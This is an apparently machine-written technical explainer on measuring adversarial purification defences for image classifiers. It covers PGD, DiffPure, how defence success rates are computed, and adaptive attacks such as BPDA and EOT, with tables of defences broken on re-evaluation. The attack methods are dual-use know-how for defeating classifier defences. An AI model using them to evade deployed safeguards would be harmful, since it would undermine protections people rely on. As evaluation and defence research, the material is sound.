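# Measuring image-cleaning defences: success on cleaned images, robustness against adaptive attack, and the cost in time and GPU memory

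## Adversarial images and defences that clean them

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake on it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. A cleaning defence, or purifier, is one way to protect a classifier. It leaves the classifier unchanged and alters every image before it reaches the classifier, to try to remove whatever an attacker added. Researchers call this process adversarial purification.

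### Perturbations, budgets and PGD

Let $x$ be a clean image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $y$ be its correct label. The change $\delta$ that an attacker adds to $x$ is the adversarial perturbation. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) framed the attacker's task as a search for the smallest $\delta$ that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong label. Most later work turns this round: it fixes a maximum size in advance and asks whether any change within that size causes an error. The maximum is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, count an attack as successful if it produces a $\delta$ with

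$$\arg\max_k\,[f(x+\delta)]_k \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, which gives each class $k$ a score and predicts the class with the highest score. The last condition ensures that the result is still a valid image.

The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure the size of the change. With $p=\infty$, the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so a budget of 8/255 lets all the red, green and blue values change at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. With $p=2$, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. Common budgets for $p=\infty$ are 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

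Attackers use gradients to find a good $\delta$, just as developers use them to train networks. The loss $L$ is a number that is high when the classifier's answer is wrong. Its gradient with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced an attack that moves every pixel value once, by $\epsilon$, in the direction that increases the loss. This single step changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to an ImageNet photograph.

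Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed perturbations. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and computes the gradient at the current image. Only the sign of each entry counts: every pixel value moves by $\alpha$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge, and the cycle repeats. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, all on the 0–255 scale.

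The number of attack steps affects the measured accuracy. With the same budget, one of their networks classified 56.1% of images correctly under the single-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

PGD became the standard attack partly because of another experiment in the same work. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The evidence came from plain classifiers, whose gradients are easy to compute, but putting a cleaner in front of the classifier can make gradients hard to compute.

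### Families of cleaner

The defended system cleans the image $x$ with a cleaner $T$ and then classifies the result, computing $f(T(x))$. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) used the same form with different notation in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. They wanted a cleaner to remove the perturbation, keep enough of the image for correct classification, and still work when the attacker has information about the cleaner.

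The simplest cleaners are fixed filters. JPEG compression and colour-depth reduction (Guo and colleagues used 3 bits) both round away small differences in pixel values. Total variation minimisation keeps a random subset of the pixels and rebuilds the smoothest image that roughly agrees with them. Image quilting discards all the attacker's pixels and rebuilds the picture from a database of a million small patches cut from clean photographs.

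A second family uses generative models, networks that learn from clean data what images normally look like. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator $G$ turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. The cleaner uses gradient descent from several random starting points to find the $z$ that minimises $\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$, then gives the classifier $G(z)$ instead of $x$. The generator is trained only on clean images, in the hope that it can reproduce the content of the picture but not the perturbation. Energy-based models instead score each image for plausibility, and the cleaner gradually changes the input to make it more plausible.

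Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, have since taken over much of this role. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (2026) attributes the shift to the models' high-quality reconstructions and robustness against unseen attacks. The best-known cleaner of this kind is DiffPure, which the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls the canonical diffusion-based defence for images.

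### How DiffPure works

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise of varying strength to clean images and teaching a network to predict the noise. To generate a new picture, they start from pure noise and have the network remove it in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which starts this denoising process partway through. The defender picks a starting time $t^*$ between $t = 0$, the image itself, and $t = 1$, pure noise.

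Cleaning begins by mixing the attacked image $x_a$ with random Gaussian noise $n$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;n .$$

The weight $\alpha(t^*)$ (unrelated to PGD's step size) falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ grows. This step needs no network and takes almost no compute. Under the noise schedule that *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives for a CIFAR-10 model, the image's weight at $t^*=0.1$ is about 0.95 and the noise's is about 0.32. Diffusion models commonly use pixel values from −1 to 1, and on that scale a budget of 8/255 is about 0.06. The typical noise on a pixel value is therefore about five times the largest change the attacker could have made.

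The cleaner then runs the generative process backwards from $t^*$ to 0. At each step the network estimates the direction of more probable images, and the algorithm moves the picture slightly that way and adds a little fresh noise. Nie and colleagues used steps of 0.001 and set $t^*=0.1$ for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, which takes about a hundred network calls. Each call needs the previous one's output, so the calls cannot run in parallel. An ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining, then labels the result. Because both stages add random noise, cleaning the same image twice gives two different pictures and possibly two different labels.

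Everything hinges on $t^*$. A perturbation is a small, fine-grained pattern, and noise drowns it: Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images draw steadily closer together as the noise increases. With too little noise the pattern survives, and at $t^*=0$ the "cleaned" image is simply the attacked one. With too much, the noise also drowns the shapes that make a cat a cat, and the diffusion model fills the gap with a plausible picture of something else. A second theorem puts a limit on how far the cleaned image $\hat{x}$ can end up from the clean original. If the network's output stays bounded, then with high probability

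$$\|\hat{x}-x\| \le \|\delta\| + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1} + C_2\,\gamma(t^*),$$

where $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$ and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The last two terms are the price of the noise. Neither theorem gives the best $t^*$, which Nie and colleagues chose by experiment. They used 0.15 on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, and 0.4 to 0.5 on photographs of faces with a budget of 16/255. The price shows up on unattacked images too: going from 0.075 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on them from 91.0% to 89.0%.

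*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports that DiffPure moves attacked images further from the clean originals. With a standard diffusion sampler on CIFAR-10, the Euclidean distance to the original rose from about 1.08 before cleaning to 3.64 after it, and a measure of perceptual similarity fell. But cleaning also brought similar images closer together. When Liu and Wei held the random draws fixed and cleaned many slightly different versions of one image, the radius of the set shrank from about 1.00 to 0.24. A clean image and its attacked version, cleaned with the same noise, therefore end up near each other, even though both have moved well away from where they started. This compression is a better reason to expect the same label for both than any return to the original.

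Researchers still disagree about how much noise to add. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) argue that existing diffusion cleaners add too little, which limits their robustness. Their method adds much more and relies on a correction step to keep the result close to the input.

### Adversarial training

The main alternative to cleaning is to change the classifier itself. In adversarial training, developers attack the network throughout its training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. Mądry and colleagues express this as a contest between two optimisations:

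$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

PGD approximately solves the inner maximisation, which is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. With a 7-step attack, each weight update takes roughly eight gradient computations, compared with one in normal training.

All of that extra computation happens during training. The finished network has the same size and architecture as an undefended one, so it classifies an image in the same time. A cleaner can be used without retraining the classifier, but it adds computation for every image for as long as the system is in use. Croce and colleagues estimate that defences that optimise at test time need up to hundreds of times as much computation for inference as a fixed model, and they question whether such defences are practical.

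Adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on clean images after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Protection also transfers poorly between kinds of attack. In figures that Nie and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, a network trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value classified 49.0% of images correctly under that attack, 19.2% under an attack with a Euclidean budget, and 4.8% under one that slightly warps the image. This poor transfer is the main argument for cleaners, because nobody trains their diffusion model against any particular attack. The two approaches can also be combined by placing an adversarially trained classifier after a cleaner.

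### What the attacker knows

A defence's measured accuracy under attack depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. A white-box attacker has full access. For defences that act at test time, Croce and colleagues take this to mean that the attacker knows about the defence and has the parameters of the classifier and any auxiliary network, such as the diffusion model, but cannot see the state of the random number generator. Samangouei and colleagues also considered an attacker who has the random seed. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

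At the other extreme, a black-box attacker has no inside knowledge and can at most submit images and see the outputs. The attacker can still succeed by training a substitute network, because images that fool the substitute often fool the target too. In the black-box tests of *Defense-GAN*, the attacker trained the substitute on 150 images plus synthetic ones that the target classifier labelled.

Grey-box covers everything between white-box and black-box, and usage varies. For NIST, it may mean knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters, or its parameters but not its training data. Work on cleaners often uses the narrower definition given by Guo and colleagues, in which the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and parameters but is unaware of the defence. Such an attacker runs PGD on $f$ alone, and the defender then cleans the resulting images. This attack is white-box with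 respect to the classifier and grey-box with respect to the whole system $f(T(x))$, so readers cannot tell from the label "white-box" alone whether the attacker took the cleaner into account.

### Forward passes, backward passes and stored activations

A network classifies an image in a forward pass, in which each layer transforms the previous layer's output and passes the result to the next. These intermediate outputs are called activations. In ordinary use, the software can discard each activation once no later layer needs it, so memory use stays modest.

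Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass. The software starts from the loss and works back through the layers, using the chain rule to calculate how much each layer's input contributed. It generally has to keep each layer's activations from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches that layer. Training uses the result to adjust the weights, whereas PGD continues the calculation to the pixels. Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass.

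For a white-box attacker, the passes have to run through the cleaner too. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(T(x)),y\big) = J_T(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=T(x)},$$

where $J_T(x)$ records how each pixel value of the cleaned image responds to each pixel value of the input. A grey-box attacker leaves $J_T$ out and computes the gradient at $x$ instead of $T(x)$. Including $J_T$ can be hard. The rounding in JPEG compression has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so its gradient carries no information, and Guo and colleagues counted this sort of obstacle as a strength of their best filters.

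The difficulty in attacking DiffPure is instead the memory needed to compute its gradient. Each step has a usable gradient, but a plain backward pass needs the activations from about a hundred consecutive steps at once. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of network calls, and Lee and Kim note that the amount is often impractical. Nie and colleagues avoided the problem with the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation and stores no intermediate results, though its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. The defender doesn't need this extra memory because cleaning an image takes only forward passes.

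Adaptive attacks also take a lot of time. An attacker who runs 20 steps of PGD and averages each gradient over 20 cleanings, because the cleaner is random, needs 400 forward and 400 backward passes through the whole defence. At about 100 diffusion-network calls per pass, that is 40,000 calls in each direction for a single image. Nie and colleagues gave the computation such attacks require as their reason for measuring accuracy under attack on 512 test images instead of the full test set.

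## What a defence success rate on cleaned images measures

The defence success rate on cleaned images is the share of attacked images that the classifier labels correctly after cleaning. Many researchers settle for measuring it with a grey-box attack, made on the classifier alone, because an attack through a diffusion cleaner can be too slow for large tests. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that one successful attack through a cleaner processed 16 images per day on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

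### Three denominators

*Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) uses the name "Defense Success Rate" and counts every attacked image. Other papers count only some of them, so a general definition needs a set $D$ of images that count:

$$\mathrm{DSR}_D = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[f(T(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}))=y_i\big].$$

$x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the attacked version of image $i$, and the term in the sum is 1 if the label after cleaning is correct and 0 otherwise. $D$ can contain all the test images, only those that the classifier got right before the attack, or only those that it got right before the attack and wrong after it.

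The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and a strong attack fools it on 900 of those. After cleaning, it labels 810 of the 900 correctly, along with 45 of the other 50. Suppose instead that a weaker attack fools the same classifier on only 300 of the 950, and that after cleaning it labels 180 of the 300 correctly, along with 620 of the other 650. In both cases, the classifier still mislabels the 50 images it got wrong before the attack.

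| Images counted (invented example) | Strong attack | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 test images | 855/1,000 = 85.5% | 800/1,000 = 80.0% |
| The 950 first classified correctly | 855/950 = 90.0% | 800/950 = 84.2% |
| Only those the attack fooled | 810/900 = 90.0% | 180/300 = 60.0% |

The headline defence success rate against the strong attack would probably be 90%. Against the weak attack, the same results could be reported as either 60% or 80%. The 80% figure is higher mainly because the classifier would have got 65% of the images right without a cleaner.

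Only the score over all images is an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of images that stay correct under every allowed perturbation. The attacker's perturbation is one of those allowed, so robust accuracy in the strong-attack case cannot exceed 85.5%, leaving aside randomness in the cleaner. The score over fooled images is 60% in the weak-attack case, but robust accuracy there could be as high as 80%. The table does not show how far below the upper bound robust accuracy is. An attack made through the cleaner might leave 35% of the 1,000 images correct without changing any entry in the table.

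Published figures have the same problem. *NatADiff* (2025) reports the attack success rate, which is the complement of the score, and counts images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack as successes. Its ViT-H classifier therefore has an "attack success rate" of 10.9% on clean images. The rate for PGD images made on a different network is 10.5% against ViT-H, so the attack had no measurable effect.

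Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, avoid this by scoring attacks on 500 images that every system under comparison labels correctly before the attack. Their accuracies on unattacked images must come from a different set, because a simple averaging filter with no randomness scores 87.0% on that set and would score 100% on the 500.

The choice of denominator can reverse the ranking of two defences. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, attacked the classifier ResNet-50 with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, on 1,024 ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell from 78.5% to zero. Cleaning the attacked images raised it to 63.2% with DiffPure and 65.6% with the paper's own EditorClean, which adds noise and has an image-editing model redraw the picture. As a share of the images that the attack fooled, those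 figures become at most 80.5% and 83.6%. But each cleaner also lowers accuracy on unattacked images, to 64.4% for DiffPure and 69.0% for EditorClean. Dividing by those accuracies gives 98% for DiffPure and 95% for EditorClean, which puts DiffPure ahead only because it lowers accuracy more on unattacked images.

### From cleaned images to robustness

A high score can suggest that a classifier that is right on original images will also be right on cleaned ones, because the cleaned images are close to the originals. The system would be robust if all of this held for every allowed perturbation.

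It is doubtful that the strongest cleaners bring attacked images close to their originals. In Liu and Wei's measurements, described above, DiffPure moved attacked images further from their originals. Wang and colleagues added random noise to images, cleaned them, and checked how each pixel value of the output responded. Some values barely changed, as they would if the cleaner had removed the noise. More shifted in the same direction whatever the noise was, and others still depended on the noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that cleaners mostly smooth or redirect perturbations and rarely reverse them. Because they tested random noise instead of an attack, their results describe the cleaners' general behaviour and not their response to the worst case. An attacker can use the values that still depended on the noise, and these overlapped across filters, JPEG compression and diffusion cleaners.

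ResNet-50 misclassifies more than a fifth of Zhao and colleagues' original photographs, so the classifier can't be assumed to be right on originals. Cleaned images are also a new kind of input. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) argues that diffusion models pull unfamiliar images towards the nearest pictures in their training data. Classifiers are trained on deliberately varied images, with shifted colours and rotations, and may handle the diffusion model's output poorly. The 14-point loss that DiffPure caused on unattacked photographs fits this account, although lost detail would also explain it. Random cleaners add errors that vary from run to run. *Keep It Real* notes that a diffusion cleaner can cause mistakes on images that the classifier otherwise gets right, which makes success rates hard to compare between defences.

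Even if both claims were true, the conclusion would not follow, because an image can be very close to a correctly classified one and still be misclassified. In Wang and colleagues' tests, PGD changed each pixel value by at most 4/255, and an undefended ResNet-50 misclassified every attacked image. The argument requires the cleaned image to be close to the original in the ways that affect the classifier's output, which can be tested directly only by running the classifier.

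The success rate is measured by running the classifier on only one perturbation per image, chosen to fool the classifier without the defence. Such perturbations can be fragile. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, found that converting attacked images back to the standard RGB format, which rounds the pixel values, restored accuracy on AutoAttack images to 38%. They explain that attacked images usually lie just across the boundary between two labels, where almost any change can move them back. Rounding restores very little of the original picture, and Dai and colleagues accept that an attack designed with the conversion in mind defeats it easily.

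Wang and colleagues measured how much the results change when the attacker takes cleaning into account. They ran 40 steps of PGD through a light diffusion cleaner with three denoising steps, averaging each gradient over five cleanings. They then passed the resulting images, unaltered, through eight other cleaners that the attacker had no access to, each in front of the same ResNet-50. The table shows the share of images still classified correctly for five of these eight cleaners.

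| Cleaner | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack through a different cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 94.0% | 36.4% |
| SSNI (diffusion, noise adjusted to each image) | 93.8% | 8.8% |
| JPEG compression | 80.6% | 17.8% |
| MimicDiffusion (diffusion guided by the attacked image) | 75.2% | 19.2% |
| Averaging filter | 68.6% | 5.8% |

DiffPure's drop from 94.0% to 36.4% is close to the drop in the invented example. The change in ranking is arguably a bigger problem for anyone who uses the score to choose a defence. SSNI and DiffPure are indistinguishable in the first column, but in the second SSNI does worse than JPEG compression. These results still understate what an attacker with full access could do, because the attack never used the cleaners it was scored against.

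### Similarity scores as evidence

Some papers support the claim of closeness with numbers that compare the cleaned image with the original. The most common is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB):

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared difference between the two images. Higher means more alike. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and again higher means more alike. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the two images' internal features in a trained neural network. It is a distance, so lower means more alike.

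The formula for PSNR shows why it is weak evidence. If an attacker changes every pixel value by the full budget $\epsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average squared difference is $\epsilon^2$ and the PSNR is $20\log_{10}(1/\epsilon)$. This gives about 30 dB for a budget of 8/255 and 36 dB for 4/255, and any smaller change scores higher. So the images that fooled ResNet-50 every time in Wang and colleagues' tests all had a PSNR of at least 36 dB before any cleaning. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* treats anything above 40 dB as visually lossless, a threshold that images attacked with a budget of 2/255 always exceed, however many labels the attack changes.

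Successful cleaning can also lower PSNR. The increase in distance that Liu and Wei measured after DiffPure corresponds to a drop of roughly 10.5 dB, so the attacked image has a much higher PSNR than the cleaned one.

SSIM and LPIPS are closer to human judgement, but adversarial perturbations exploit the difference between what people notice and what a classifier responds to. In their main experiments, which tested image editing, not classification, Zhao and colleagues cleaned pictures that carried a perturbation meant to disrupt AI editing, edited them, and compared the results with edits of the untouched originals. For one type of perturbation, JPEG compression only reduced the LPIPS distance to the original from 0.258 to 0.232, while a diffusion cleaner called GridPure reduced it to 0.117. Yet the edits made after JPEG compression were closer to the edits of the originals than those made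 after GridPure, with a PSNR of 18.35 dB against 16.58 dB. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a cleaner has to neutralise the perturbation, and that restoring the pixels is not enough.

Researchers also use newer similarity measures that compare what images depict. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, compared cleaned and original images using features from two large vision models, DINO and CLIP. Their cleaner keeps the coarse structure of the attacked image, which perturbations affect least. On attacked inputs, it scored 0.877 on DINO similarity, against 0.820 for DiffPure, and 0.956 on CLIP similarity, against 0.949. These scores are reasonable evidence that the cleaner preserves content, but they are little help in judging its robustness or in choosing between conflicting measurements of it. On CIFAR-10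 with a budget of 8/255, 89.1%, 77.4% or 59.4% of images were still classified correctly with the same defence, depending on which of three attacks Pei and colleagues used.

Adding similarity to the success rate makes the result harder to interpret. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* ranks defences by

$$0.5\cdot\mathrm{DSR} + 0.3\cdot\min\!\left(\tfrac{\mathrm{PSNR}}{40},1\right) + 0.2\cdot\max(\mathrm{SSIM},0).$$

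A cleaner that does nothing has a success rate of zero against an attack with a budget of 4/255 that fools the classifier every time. If PSNR is measured against the clean original, this cleaner still gets at least 0.27 from the PSNR term, plus most of the 0.2 available for SSIM. Similarity is worth reporting when people will look at the cleaned images, but it belongs in a separate column.

### When an unaware attacker is the right test

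A defence success rate measures how well a defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it. This is the right measure when the attacker made the perturbation before anyone chose the cleaner and can't respond afterwards. Examples include a collection of attacked images made before the defence existed, and images from an attacker who runs a public tool against a popular classifier and never checks the result.

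The clearest case is image protection, where the usual roles of attacker and defender are reversed. An artist or photographer adds a perturbation to a picture before publishing it, so that AI tools will fail to edit it or imitate its style. Anyone who downloads the picture can then take their time choosing a cleaner, and the owner cannot update copies already downloaded. Zhao and colleagues tested six protection methods on 2,100 editing tasks under these conditions. For AdvPaint, the method that disrupted editing most, edits of protected pictures had a PSNR of 13.83 dB relative to edits of the originals. Cleaning the protected pictures with EditorClean before editing raised this to 19.35 dB, almost the same as the 19.58 dB for unprotected pictures put through the same cleaner. *Fragile by Design* (2025) similarly found that DiffPure defeated two protections against personalised image generation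 at its default setting and at weaker and stronger ones.

Even in this setting, the result applies only to current protections. Their makers could optimise the next version through a popular cleaner. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such perturbations might survive other cleaners too, although they tested classifiers, not editing tools.

The score can also be used to screen out weak defences during development. If a defence does badly over all images against an unaware attacker, its robust accuracy must be at least as bad, so there is no need to use compute on an adaptive attack. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) used the score this way in *NAPPure*, for a cleaner that handles blur, occlusion and warping as well as ordinary perturbations. They tuned two settings on images attacked without the cleaner, then ran a white-box attack on the finished defence. For warped traffic signs, tuning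 accuracy ranged from 4% to 57% across settings, which ruled out many bad ones. The chosen setting scored 51.4% under the white-box attack. The small gap between the tuning and white-box scores could mean that the defence is sound or that the white-box attack was weak, and the tuning score can't show which.

The assumption that attackers don't know about the cleaner is much harder to justify for a service they can probe repeatedly. Someone whose attack fails has a reason to find out why, and the best-known cleaners are public.

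### How recent papers report the score

The measurement is more common than the name "defence success rate". *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* is unusually clear about what its version means. It states that the attacker has full access to the model but doesn't know about the defence, and it describes its success rates as upper bounds. It also calls this setting "white-box", although the attacker has white-box access only to the classifier.

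More often, papers call this measurement robust accuracy. Zhao and colleagues use that heading for the 63.2% and 65.6% described above. They state in their appendix, "We do not differentiate through the purifier", and call the setting non-adaptive, so a careful reader can work out what the column contains. They also write that the figure directly reflects how effective the defence is, which is true only against an attacker unaware of the defence. Dai and colleagues report 38.7% for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at the same budget, under an attack that used gradients from an approximation of the cleaner. The two papers used different samples of images, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 25 points.

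Work on image protection and deepfakes uses a similar term differently. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (2026) defines a defence's success rate as the share of images on which the added perturbation disrupts the generator's output. *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025) also reverses the usual reading of similarity scores, counting a low PSNR or SSIM as success because the defence aims to spoil the edit. A cleaner that scored well by the usual definition would make these defences fail.

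Other tasks need their own baselines. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) attacked detectors that separate real photographs from AI-generated ones, cleaned the images and reported accuracy at five cleaning strengths. Half of each test set was real and half generated, so guessing would score 50%, compared with 0.1% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In medical imaging, *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* reports a "recovery rate". Denoising raised the average overlap between predicted and true outlines from 0.47 to 0.57 after one attack, a recovery of 35.57%. After another attack, recovery was 20.60%, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

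In some evaluations, the attack takes only part of the defence into account. The cleaner of Dai and colleagues first blurs the image with an averaging filter and then sharpens it with a diffusion model. They describe their adaptive attacks as white-box, but their code for the blurring stage blocks gradients, so they computed gradients through the diffusion stage alone. On CIFAR-10, the defence kept 80.9% of images correct under their strongest PGD attack. MimicDiffusion, which was the best earlier cleaner in their comparison on that classifier or within a fraction of a point of it, kept 68.2%. The 80.9% therefore measures accuracy against an attack that accounts for only one of the defence's two stages. An attacker could include the blurring stage by rewriting the filter so that gradients pass through it, because averaging neighbouring pixels is a simple linear operation with a well-defined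 gradient.

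## Robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the defence

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a defended classifier labels correctly whatever perturbation the attacker chooses within the budget. Where a defence success rate depends on one perturbation per image, robust accuracy depends on the worst one:

$$\mathrm{RA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(T(x_i+\delta))=y_i\big].$$

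Here $n$ is the number of test images and $\mathcal{S}$, as before, is the set of allowed perturbations. Because the minimum is inside the sum, an image counts as correct only if the predicted label is right for every perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$. If the cleaner is random, the definition also needs a rule for images that are classified correctly after some cleanings but not others.

### Why every attack gives an upper bound

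Nobody can check every perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a budget of 8/255 leaves up to 17 options for each, or about $10^{3780}$ possible images. An attack searches this set and returns one candidate $\hat\delta_i$ for each image. Since the candidate is itself in $\mathcal{S}$,

$$\mathrm{RA} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(T(x_i+\hat\delta_i))=y_i\big].$$

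Researchers measure the right-hand side. If their attack uses too few steps, a bad gradient or buggy code, it misses errors and the measured accuracy goes up. A high figure can therefore mean a strong defence or a weak attack.

*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tests a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The defence includes a detector for attacked images, so the attacker has to cause a wrong answer without triggering the detector. A single setting controls how much weight the attack gives to avoiding detection. With the setting at 0, 0.1 and 1, the defence kept 39.6%, 27.2% and 34.7% of images correct. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 27.2%, and testing only the first setting would have given a figure 12 points higher.

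Evaluators can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy by running several attacks and counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. This can give a much lower figure than the best single attack. For example, if two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under either attack but 0% when both are counted.

### Adaptive attacks, BPDA and EOT

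*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. The attacker is limited only by the threat model, which is the set of stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and may change. If the developers later alter the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. A standard package such as AutoAttack is not adaptive by itself, because it was not designed for a particular defence.

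Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of each claimed robustness against a white-box attacker, but none provided a proof. Seven appeared strong because of what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which don't lead the attack to the perturbations that cause errors, even though these exist. Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. In others, the gradient changes with every random draw, or vanishes or explodes as it passes through a long chain of computations. A cleaner can have all of these problems at once.

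Their answer to steps without a useful slope was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass but, in the backward pass, replaces the awkward step with a similar function that has a usable gradient. A cleaner is supposed to return roughly the image it received, so the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

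$$\nabla_x L\big(f(T(x)),y\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=T(x)} .$$

The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version and applies it to the original. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack may need more steps. The forward pass must still use the real cleaning step. When Athalye and colleagues used an approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely.

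For random defences they used expectation over transformation (EOT). A perturbation that beats one random cleaning may fail against the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over $K$ cleanings with fresh random draws $r_k$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(T_r(x)),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f(T_{r_k}(x)),y\big).$$

An attack that uses these tools can still be weak. The identity is a poor replacement for a diffusion cleaner because the cleaner changes even clean images considerably. Wang and colleagues' attack through a light diffusion cleaner succeeded against DiffPure on 63.6% of images, but on only 15.8% when they used the identity in the backward pass. Gradient errors have also inflated many published results for diffusion cleaners.

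### Re-evaluations from 2018 to 2024

Later researchers repeatedly attacked published defences and found much lower accuracy than first reported. The table gives results for six defences that alter the input image. They come from Athalye and colleagues, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) and *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024). The data sets and budgets differ, so the rows are not comparable.

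| Defence | Images | Accuracy in earlier tests | Accuracy after re-evaluation | Re-evaluated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best filters of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| ME-Net | CIFAR-10 | 35% | 15% | Tramèr and colleagues |
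| Mixup Inference | CIFAR-10 | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Sabre | CIFAR-10 | about 89% | 0% | Carlini |

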